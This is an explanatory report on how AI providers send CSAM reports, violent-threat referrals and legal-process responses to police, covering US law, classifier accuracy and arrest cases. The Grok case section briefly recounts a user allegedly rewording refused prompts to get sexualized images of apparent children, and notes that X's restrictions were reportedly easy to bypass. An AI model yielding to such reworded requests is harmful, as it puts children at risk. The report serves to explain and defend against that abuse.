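# How AI providers refer misuse to law enforcement: mandatory reports, threat referrals and subpoenas

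## How a chatbot conversation reaches the police

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model as a service and can see what its users submit. Examples include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXSI, formerly xAI (Grok). Providers check what people type and upload for signs of misuse. When they find any, they usually deal with the user themselves, by warning them or closing their account. Sometimes they also report the user to the police, or to a body that passes the report to the police. Such a report is called a referral, whether it is voluntary or required by law.

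Chatbot conversations reach the police in three ways. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to police. The law also allows, but does not require, providers to report a user who seems about to hurt someone. Finally, police can serve a provider with a subpoena or search warrant, which the provider must answer.

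The routes differ widely in volume. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, about 700 a day, and 794 government requests for user data in the same period. Threat referrals are rarer still. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September, roughly two a day. None of these figures is a count of people, because OpenAI may, for example, file several NCMEC reports about one user or about one image that turns up twice.

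### From the flag to the referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) outlines the company's process for handling violent users. The post is the company's own account and gives little detail. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* complained that OpenAI had still shared little about the system behind the process. The post is good evidence for the order of the steps, but not for how well any of them works.

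The first step is an automated flag, for which OpenAI uses several tools. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it can only find images that someone has already catalogued. Blocklists similarly stop only what is on a fixed list. A classifier is a model that scores content for signs of a given kind of misuse, so it can catch new images and threats. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer.

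Classifiers make mistakes, and each false alarm can lead a stranger to view an innocent user's material. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier it had built with NCMEC, along with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48 percent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be CSAM.

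Threats in text are harder to detect because one message often means little alone. OpenAI says it looks for warning signs across a long conversation, or across several. It had already described a similar approach to scammers, hackers and propagandists in October 2025, when Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quoted its focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior". Besides using software to detect misuse, OpenAI accepts reports of content from other people, as its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains.

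Trained staff then review the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. Lesser breaches may bring only a warning or a restriction.

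Staff may not review every flag. OpenAI says in the April post that trained personnel assess flagged accounts and conversations, but in its May description of content moderation it says that staff "may review" flagged content. The company has since added penalties that software can apply. In October, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would gain the ability to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account if this happens several times.

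Most flagged accounts seem to go no further than the first human review. OpenAI gave no counts in April, so this is an inference from its statement that most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user, and only a "limited subset" of cases goes further. How the rest divide between dismissals and bans is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it closed some user reports without action because reviewers found no violation. The figure of 200 referrals does not help much here because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI published it without the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

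OpenAI investigates the remaining cases in more depth. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases. If staff conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. It must report CSAM whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

In the cases that follow, company staff or automated company systems make the report. The chatbot does not contact the police during a conversation. News coverage often fails to make this distinction. The Polish newspaper Super Express headlined its account of a Florida case *Planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki z ChatemGPT! AI zawiadomiło służby*, crediting "AI" with alerting the authorities, but the article describes OpenAI passing information to the FBI. Anthropic's procedure appears similar from outside the company. According to Business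 Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, when a woman in Lee County, Florida, typed a threat to Claude, the company's safety systems flagged it, and a human reviewer judged it credible and reported it.

It is unclear how closely Anthropic's internal steps resemble OpenAI's. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's published policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

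### Who decides, and what leaves the company

Congress requires providers to report CSAM to NCMEC, though a provider still has to judge whether a given file or conversation falls under that duty. Police often call the report a CyberTip, after NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to OpenAI's child safety report for the first half of 2025, a CyberTip can include information about the user, information about the child, and the illegal content itself. NCMEC reviews the CyberTip and sends it to a police agency.

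A provider decides for itself whether to make a threat referral, without a judge's approval. It also largely decides what to send, and in two cases OpenAI seems to have sent only the user's side of the conversation. The Florida officer who assessed the case in Super Express worked from the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. In Brazil, according to Rijo, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI told the FBI that he had discussed killing his son, and the farmer's lawyer objects that investigators received his queries but none of the answers. The objection has some force, because a violent message reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested a crime story or had been encouraging the user for weeks, and someone who sees only the user's messages cannot tell whether either happened.

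Police initiate legal process, which is a formal demand such as a subpoena, court order or search warrant. A judge must approve a warrant. The provider checks that the demand is valid and hands over what it specifies, which can include both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology center at Stanford, quotes OpenAI as including text and files "input or output" in its responses to warrants.

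OpenAI reports that from July to December 2025 it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 demands for account information and 62 of 75 demands for content.

Users are also more likely to learn of a government demand than of a referral. In its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI (2026) commits to notifying the user before it answers a government demand, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. This commitment does not cover reports that OpenAI initiates.

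Emergency requests fall between the second and third routes. Police who believe someone's life is in danger can ask for data without a subpoena or warrant, and the provider can choose whether to disclose it. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data for one.

One route can also lead to another. A referral may give police a name and a few alarming messages, and police can then seek a warrant for the rest of the account. OpenAI warns that it may not keep the records in the meantime unless police ask it to. If they ask, it will preserve the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again.

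### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, limits what a provider can send to police. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), Congress passed it to protect stored messages that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution may not cover. The amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that a person has shared with someone else. Anyone who sends an email shares it with the email company.

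The Act applies to two kinds of service that are open to the public: those that let people send and receive electronic communications, such as email and social media, and those that store or process data for customers, such as cloud computing. It is not fully settled whether a chatbot fits either description, but Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does, and that prompts and replies both count as content.

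Almost all of the Act's rules depend on whether data is content or non-content. Content is what a user typed, uploaded or received. Non-content data is account information, such as the user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. In FindLaw's (2024) text of the statute, a covered provider may not knowingly disclose content to anyone. It may not give non-content data to a government body, but it may share that data with private parties.

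Both rules then have exceptions, and each of the three routes runs through one of them:

- A provider may disclose content and account records to NCMEC in connection with a CSAM report.
- It may disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- It may disclose them in response to legal process.

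A provider can also disclose content if the user consents, or as needed to protect its own rights or property. It may also give police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, although a company that scans conversations on purpose would seem to have trouble claiming that it found the content inadvertently.

Because the emergency exception uses the word "may," it permits disclosure but does not require it. Under this Act, a provider breaks no rule by keeping quiet about a credible threat, or by calling the police in good faith and turning out to be wrong.

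The Act provides for several kinds of legal demand, which require progressively stronger grounds. A subpoena requires only that the records be relevant to the investigation. For one common type of court order, police must present specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause. A subpoena or court order is often enough for non-content data. Content usually requires a warrant, though Congressional Research Service attorney Jimmy Balser describes some old exceptions, such as one for certain messages more than 180 days old. OpenAI's policy is simpler and stricter, requiring a warrant or its equivalent for any content that police request, except in emergencies. SpaceXSI asks for "appropriate legal process" without stating which kind of demand each kind of data requires.

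### Arrest, charge and conviction

A referral gives police a lead, but they still have to find the person and decide whether they meant what they wrote. In the Florida case that OpenAI reported to the FBI, federal agents passed two months of messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office, where an officer concluded that they showed repeated planning and not just outbursts. Before arresting the man, officers also contacted his former girlfriend to make sure she was safe, and she described his jealous and controlling behavior. He had also been sending her pictures of guns.

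Reports of such cases tend not to distinguish between arrests, charges and convictions. An arrest means that police have taken someone into custody on suspicion. A charge is a formal accusation of a particular crime, and in the US a prosecutor normally decides whether to pursue one. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a guilty verdict. The Palm Beach man was arrested, charged and convicted. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three offenses, including stalking and threats to kill, and received eight years of probation. The woman in Lee County faces a felony charge, which the state still has to prove. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet, and he denies guilt.

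A referral can also end with none of the three. In August 2026 Anthropic told San Francisco police that a Claude user had claimed to own a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. According to Brinsa, the man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and as of September 4 he had not been arrested or charged.

The federal Stored Communications Act requires the attorney general to report to two congressional committees each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. The report must give the number of accounts involved and summarize the basis for disclosures of content where the investigation closed without charges. The requirement does not cover calls to city police departments, such as Anthropic's call in San Francisco.

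## The US duty to report child sexual abuse material, and how OpenAI meets it

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, creates the duty to report CSAM. It applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two kinds of company that the Stored Communications Act covers, so the same doubt about whether a chatbot fits either description applies here. OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, still file reports with NCMEC.

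### What the law requires

A provider must report to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent federal crime of child sexual exploitation, such as making, sharing or possessing CSAM. The report must include the provider's contact details. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning or about to commit such a crime, the provider may report but does not have to. For example, a provider must report an upload that its moderator recognizes as CSAM, but can choose whether to report a user's plan to obtain some.

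The section does not require a provider to monitor its users or scan what they upload, and a provider breaks no rule if CSAM passes through its service unnoticed. There is a constitutional reason for this. If a company searches because the government orders it to, it may count as the government's agent, and a court could then exclude what it finds as the product of a warrantless search. Because the section leaves searching up to the company, the number of reports it files depends on how hard it looks as well as on how much abuse there is.

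The section does not define what counts as knowledge when software flags the material. A classifier's score is weaker evidence than a hash match. *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, recommends that a person review such signals before anything goes to NCMEC, because automatic reports at low confidence would add to investigators' work.

Providers also decide what to put in a report. The law lists details they may include, such as the user's email and IP addresses, the time of an upload, the user's location and the files themselves, but it doesn't require any of them, and police need more than a bare report. OpenAI proposes that each report cover who the user is, what they uploaded or typed, where they are and when it happened, if the provider has that information. A report from an AI provider should also include the prompt and state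 whether the image seems to be AI-generated. If the suspicion is based on a conversation, the report should include enough of it to make the meaning clear.

A provider that files a report must keep its contents for a year and may keep them longer. Before 2024 the period was 90 days, so an investigator who reached a report late could find the evidence gone.

A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. In the 2022 edition of the U.S. Code, the limits were $150,000 and $300,000 for all providers. Because the failure must be knowing and willful, an honest misjudgment about a borderline image carries no fine.

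The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, raised the fines and lengthened the retention period. It also added two crimes that providers must report, online enticement (using the internet to draw a child into sexual activity) and child sex trafficking (selling or buying a child for sex). Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the Act, and the crime itself is unlikely to have become twelve times as common in two years.

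The two new crimes probably matter less for chatbots than for social media, because both usually involve an adult in contact with a child or with a trafficker. For 2025, NCMEC counted only about 3,000 reports of AI-assisted exploitation that did not center on abusive images, such as grooming by chat.

### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC opened the CyberTipline in 1998. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. NCMEC first works out where the offense took place so it can send the report to the right police force. About 77 percent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the US, 9 percent concerned users in the US, and the rest had no known origin. US reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional groups of police units, and to other local, state and federal agencies.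 If NCMEC cannot identify the state, it makes the report available to federal agencies. It also has links to police in 170 countries and territories.

NCMEC staff also read chats and files to identify urgent cases. In 2025, they escalated more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, or about one in every 400 reports.

Much of the remaining work is recognizing old material. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Analysts label new files with details such as the child's approximate age, and software then recognizes later copies of the same file. After at least three reviews have confirmed that a file is CSAM, NCMEC adds its hash to a list that 78 companies use voluntarily, so one provider's report can help another catch the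 same image.

An actionable report has enough information for police to begin an investigation, usually including details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. NCMEC calls these reports "referrals" and the rest "informational". Informational reports either contain too little information or concern a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received, so it presumably counted some more than once.

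More than 10 percent of companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offense took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI, and X.AI, now SpaceXSI. Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved in early 2026. OpenAI is not on the list, so at least half of its reports presumably contained enough information to locate the offense. According to The Washington Times (2026), Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to several companies about reports with too little data to protect children or prosecute suspects.

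AI-related reports are especially uneven. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million of them in 2025, but the 1.1 million from Amazon AI Services gave police nothing to act on. NCMEC divides the others as follows:

| AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025, without Amazon AI Services | Number (more than) |
|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | 133,000 |
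| Users trying to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts | 30,000 |
| CSAM found in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About 40 percent of these reports did not make clear how AI was involved in the offense. Successful generation of abuse material made up a small share of the rest, far smaller than the share involving alteration of existing files.

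### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that its child safety team reports every instance of CSAM, including uploads and requests, to NCMEC and immediately bans the account.

Uploads and requests provide quite different evidence. An upload is a file the user already had. OpenAI has seen people upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, or use it in a sexual role-play. With a request, the user asks the model to make something, and the model should refuse. A report about a request may therefore concern an image that never existed, leaving police with the user's words but no file.

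The reporting rule only partly covers written fiction. Some users try to get ChatGPT to write stories that put children in sexual situations. OpenAI bans these users, but in its 2025 post it promises to report them to NCMEC only when apparent CSAM is involved. Someone who typed a story and uploaded nothing may therefore face no consequence beyond the ban.

To find known images, OpenAI uses hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software. It uses a Thorn classifier to look for new ones. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also describes blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, and classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. The company has trouble testing these defenses because US law forbids possessing or creating CSAM, and OpenAI understands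 the ban to cover tests that try to make its own models produce it.

When OpenAI finds signs of ongoing abuse, its investigators look into it further and send NCMEC a supplemental report, which NCMEC can prioritize.

OpenAI also sells its models to developers, who build them into their own apps. If one of an app's users tries to upload or generate CSAM, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. OpenAI cuts off developers who let a pattern of abuse persist. But it may know very little about the user, because its *CSAM guidance* asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user and to scramble email addresses and usernames first to protect privacy. The developer would then hold the name that police need, which may be why the guidance also tells developers to register with NCMEC and keep their own records.

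### Why the count rose

The figures for the first half of 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the later figures come from OpenAI. The table compares the same six months of each year, and the last column is calculated by division.

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
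| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports grew 79-fold between the first two periods, while the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in early 2024 and one a year later. OpenAI seems to have switched from sending several items together to filing roughly one report per item, which alone would more than triple the number of reports. Its April 2026 proposals recommend that providers instead bundle reports by user or incident to spare NCMEC and the police duplicate work, but OpenAI's own reports still averaged one piece of content each in the first half of 2026.

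User growth cannot explain a 23-fold rise in a year. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and 23 times that would be 2.3 billion, several times its actual audience in mid-2025. User growth is a better explanation for the 69 percent rise between 2025 and 2026.

Image uploads probably account for more of the first jump. Each new way to upload a picture to ChatGPT gives OpenAI more files to check and possibly report. NCMEC's breakdown fits this explanation, because most of the AI-related cases it could classify involved files that users already had. But the breakdown covers the whole industry and doesn't separate out OpenAI. The 2026 count may also include reports from Sora, OpenAI's video app, which came out in September 2025, too late for the 2025 figure.

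Because the duty to report depends on actual knowledge, a flag that nobody examines may never lead to a report. A company that hires more reviewers or buys a better classifier will therefore report more even if its users' behavior doesn't change. The counts do not show this effect separately from that of image uploads, and the two probably work together, since more uploads produce more flags to review.

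Repeat reports about the same user or image inflate the total by an unknown amount. If each file gets its own report, someone who uploads 50 files could account for 50 reports. Supplemental reports also count, but OpenAI writes them for egregious cases, such as the production of CSAM or ongoing abuse, so they are probably a small part of the total.

The REPORT Act is a weaker explanation for the rise. It became law in May 2024, near the end of the first period, but the crimes it made reportable account for few of the AI-related reports NCMEC receives. The rise reflects how much OpenAI looks at and how it files reports more than any change in the number of offenders. Still, police now have far more reports from OpenAI to sort through than they had in 2024.

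### The November 2026 classifier

OpenAI offers the image classifier it released on November 16, 2026, free to vetted organizations. Reviewers can use its scores to decide which images to look at first. A separate signal indicates whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators work out whether there is a real child to find.

The 48 percent drop in flags implies that at least 48 percent of the flags from OpenAI's older tool were false alarms. For every 100 images the older tool flagged, the new one would flag 52, and both sets would contain about the same number of abusive images, which cannot be more than 52. The older tool's share of false alarms could be much higher, because "twice as likely" to contain abuse could mean a rise from 40 percent to 80 percent or from 4 percent to 8 percent.

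Three outside companies tested the classifier, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives their results:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells content moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

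These numbers measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. fal's figure measures how often a confident flag is right, and more than a quarter of those flags did not turn out to be new CSAM. SafetyKit's figure measures how much the tool catches, which is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate because a tool that flagged everything would catch 100 percent. The invideo AI result depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

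UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports that people must still review the results of OpenAI's classifier, and that OpenAI will not give it to individual developers without training in this kind of review.

OpenAI is also giving AI tools to US child-safety police units. The first tool will help investigators read long chat logs and the records that companies return under legal process, find connections, and build timelines that link to the original material. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a program in which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, so one company may learn about a user whom another has banned.

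### Warnings before reports

The same announcement describes a new response to ChatGPT users who try to find abusive material. When the system flags an attempt, it interrupts the conversation, explains the consequences and points the user toward specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, then account closure or a report to the authorities.

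The approach is based on the idea that some people will stop if someone interrupts them early. OpenAI took advice from Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which work to prevent child sexual abuse, and from academics who have evaluated deterrent messages.

According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, OpenAI's help pages provide for a suspension only "in some cases" and give no standard length, which is looser than a fixed 24-hour pause. The user receives an email with the reason and can appeal, but the account stays suspended during the appeal. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not yet business and education workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

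This is a marked change of tone from September 2025, when OpenAI promised to report every upload and request and to ban the account immediately. It also seems hard to reconcile with section 2258A, which requires OpenAI to report any CSAM upload it knows about, including a user's first, even if it also warns the user.

The two may be consistent, because the warnings seem to be aimed at requests, where the duty to report is less clear. Federal law punishes attempts to produce or obtain CSAM, but a single ambiguous prompt, which ChatGPT refuses, may not amount to an apparent attempt. In its April proposals, OpenAI asks states to make clear that their laws cover deliberate attempts made through prompts, which suggests that the company thinks some of those laws are unclear. If a prompt falls short of an apparent crime, OpenAI can lawfully warn the user and wait to see whether they try again. Repeated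 attempts would be better evidence of intent, so a report about them would be more useful to police than a report about one ambiguous prompt.

Software can show a warning and pause an account before any person has read the conversation, so OpenAI could argue that it had no actual knowledge at that point. Business Today's description is consistent with this, since permanent closure follows a separate review. The law would allow it, because providers have no duty to look for this material. But a user who made a serious attempt and then stopped, or moved to another service, might never be reviewed by a person or reported to NCMEC.

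Alternatively, little may have changed for NCMEC. The "authorities" in the announcement may be the police, whom OpenAI would contact directly in the worst cases while still filing a CyberTip in every case. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* refers to reports to "law enforcement authorities", which fits this reading because NCMEC is a nonprofit. Future counts should offer a clue, since OpenAI's total will probably fall in 2027 if it has stopped reporting first requests, even if people misuse ChatGPT just as often.

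Business Today reports that a flagged chat disappears from the user's history and that the user cannot reopen it, though OpenAI may still keep its own copy. If OpenAI reports the user, it must preserve the contents of the report for a year.

### Other providers and the UK

OpenAI's count is hard to compare with other companies' counts. Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but, as Briefly notes, does not specify what share involves AI. Google also runs a search engine, an email service and a video site, so readers could infer little about Gemini from its total.

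Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies use the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form differently. One company may tick it because a user typed an abusive prompt, and another because it found an old photograph in training data. The total number of ticked boxes therefore combines reports about people who may be dangerous with reports about files that have no known user. Comparing AI providers would require at least the number of separate users and a breakdown by uploads, requests and training data.

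The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a similar duty. The Act provides for companies to report directly to the National Crime Agency, a police body, rather than through a nonprofit as in the US. It covers search services and services where users share content with one another, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. Companies based abroad must report only UK-linked content that they have not already reported elsewhere. An American provider that reports everything to NCMEC should have little left to report to the National Crime Agency, because NCMEC already passes reports about British users to UK police.

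## Reports on Grok users that led to arrests

US police arrested several men in 2026 after xAI reported them to NCMEC for what they had uploaded to Grok or made with it. Police records from the time call Grok's owner, now SpaceXSI, either xAI or SpaceXAI. In a lawsuit that July, the company said its reports had led to at least 244 arrests so far that year, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). Only a few of these arrests have a detailed public record. The accusations against the men in the AI providers' cases below were still unproven when the news reports appeared.

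### From the report to the arrest

The most complete timeline comes from a case in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Prosecutors say a 66-year-old man uploaded or shared 37 image files through Grok between April 15 and 25, 2026. CBS News reported in *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* that NCMEC received xAI's reports about the files at the end of May. If that is right, xAI took about a month to report them, perhaps because nobody there knew about them sooner. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, put the number of CyberTips at seven.

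A CyberTip usually identifies an account rather than a person, so the Bucks County detectives traced the email address and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to subscriber records for the man's home. On June 5 they searched the home under a warrant and found the reported account on his phone, along with multiple computer-generated files depicting minors. Four days later he appeared in court on felony charges, including sexual abuse of children, and the court set bail at $200,000.

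Police can subpoena subscriber records, as they did in a Nashville case. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord reported an account that had sent another user a possibly AI-generated image of a naked boy. Nashville Banner's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026) reports that a detective subpoenaed Google for the subscriber behind the IP address, and that Google's answer led police to a man's home. The tip reached Nashville police after roughly two months, and they made an arrest nearly eight months later.

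A subpoena is enough at this stage because a subscriber's name and address are non-content data. But an internet connection may serve a whole household, so police still have to work out who used the account, which is one reason they later search phones and computers.

The table lists five arrests that followed reports from AI providers.

| Home of the accused | Who reported him | Date of the tip | Arrest |
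|---|---|---|---|
| Apopka, Florida | OpenAI | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Gray Court, South Carolina | xAI | Between December 2025 and February 2026 | February 26, 2026 |
| Bucks County, Pennsylvania | xAI | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Parkland, Florida | xAI | May 2026 | July 10, 2026 |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Google, then xAI | March and May 2026 | August 2026 |

Most of these arrests came within about three months of the AI provider's tip. Police rarely announce tips that led nowhere or that nobody has opened yet, so they may take much longer to act on a typical tip.

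### What the AI provider's report added

In the Nashville Grok case, police could probably have acted without xAI's report. In March, Google had told NCMEC about 50 CSAM files in one account connected to a 39-year-old man and 36 in another. In May, xAI reported that an account connected to him had uploaded 153 files to Grok, which brought the total from 86 to 239, unless some files appear in both companies' reports. xAI's report also made it harder for him to argue that someone else had broken into his Google accounts, because the intruder would have needed access to his Grok account too.

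A police spokesperson told the Nashville Banner that the images behind the current charges were not AI-generated, though some of the man's other files might be, and that more charges were possible. He is accused of uploading existing files to Grok, but the public record does not show what he asked it to do with them.

xAI's report was much more important in Parkland, Florida. The South Florida Internet Crimes Against Children task force received the tip from NCMEC in May, and detectives linked the X account to a 25-year-old man. According to WPLG Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026), the arrest report accuses him of creating 29 sexual abuse images of girls who appeared to be between 5 and 9. xAI employees viewed the images before reporting them. Detectives think the images were derived from photographs of real children, so there may be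 victims to identify.

When someone makes an image with a chatbot, the provider may have the prompt, any photograph the user supplied and the resulting image. A phone might contain only the image, with nothing to show whether its owner made or downloaded it. An AI provider's report can therefore help prove who created an image, which a storage service's report usually can't.

A record of failed attempts can also be useful evidence. In July, xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had already arrested. *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (International Business Times UK, 2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that he opened two accounts under different identities in December 2025, then uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and asked Grok for sexually explicit versions. When Grok refused some prompts involving an apparent child, he allegedly reworded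 them and tried again. If the logs match these allegations, he would have trouble claiming that he typed one careless request or misunderstood what Grok would produce.

The complaint doesn't specify how many images Grok made for him. xAI also had an interest in showing that it catches offenders, because it was facing worldwide criticism over sexualized deepfakes. Greer News (2026), a local outlet, independently supports part of xAI's account, writing that CyberTipline reports led investigators to the man. He faces eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor, and the criminal case was still pending when xAI sued.

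Grok's weak safeguards may also help explain why so many of these cases involve it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County man accused of creating child porn using X's AI chatbot* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. X restricted sexualized images of real people in January, but the nonprofit Common Sense Media found the restrictions easy to bypass, and the Bucks County files date from April. When a chatbot fulfills a request for a sexualized image of a child, police get the image as well as the prompt, and possessing the image can itself be a crime.

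OpenAI's reports have also led to arrests. In September 2025, the Florida Department of Law Enforcement received a tip from NCMEC that an OpenAI user had accessed images of child sexual exploitation. The agency identified a 55-year-old man from Apopka. Its press release, *FDLE arrests Apopka man for possession of child sexual abuse material* (2025), alleges that he had downloaded abuse images and videos of children as young as five. Investigators determined that he had also filmed young girls in bathing suits at his workplace. Agents searched his home on December 11 and seized several devices. Police arrested him on six counts of possession, and he could face more after the forensic examination.

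The tip in that case mattered mainly because it gave police a reason to investigate. It concerned images that an OpenAI user had accessed, and the investigation found a man who had access to real girls at work. In its account, the state does not specify which OpenAI product he used or whether he tried to generate anything.

An arrest involving Grok does not always start with a report from xAI. Nashville police arrested another man in April 2026 on suspicion of generating abuse images with Grok. Broderick reports in *Nashville man accused of using Grok AI to generate images* that police searched the man's home after several CyberTips about an online account, but does not say which company sent them. Counting news stories that mention Grok would therefore be a poor way to check xAI's figure of 244.

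### The defense in Parkland

The Parkland man's father told CBS Miami that the arrest was unjust (*Parkland man accused in AI-generated child pornography case after tip from Grok*). He said his son has the mental capacity of a fourth grader and has had physical and cognitive impairments since infancy. He believes the app attracted his son because he enjoys drawing.

The arrest report lists 11 counts. The man was out of jail on bond when CBS Miami reported the case, and his lawyer said that prosecutors had not yet formally filed charges. The lawyer planned to ask for a transfer to mental health court and a ruling on whether the man is competent, meaning able to understand the proceedings and help with his defense. If a court finds him incompetent, the criminal case generally cannot go ahead unless he becomes competent.

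If the father is right about the impairment, it would have been hard for xAI to detect. Its employees could see the images and the account, but they had no duty to find out who the user was or what he understood, and they would have had to report apparent CSAM regardless. Police, prosecutors and the court are responsible for weighing his condition, and they learn about it only after the report has started an investigation.

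### Opening a reported file without a warrant

A defendant can also challenge how police obtained the evidence. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a company that chooses to scan its own service does not violate it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a conviction on this ground in State v. Rauch Sharak. The court treated Google as a private actor and found that police had only repeated Google's search, according to FindLaw's text of the ruling.

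The private-search doctrine comes from United States v. Jacobsen, a 1984 Supreme Court case. FedEx employees had opened a package, and federal agents then looked inside it without a warrant. The court allowed this because the agents could learn nothing that the employees had not already learned, given the "virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else of significance.

The doctrine is easy to apply to the images in Parkland, because xAI employees had viewed them. Courts disagree about how it applies to files that software flagged but no employee opened. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and had gone further than AOL's search. The legal problem can therefore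 arise at NCMEC, before a report reaches the police.

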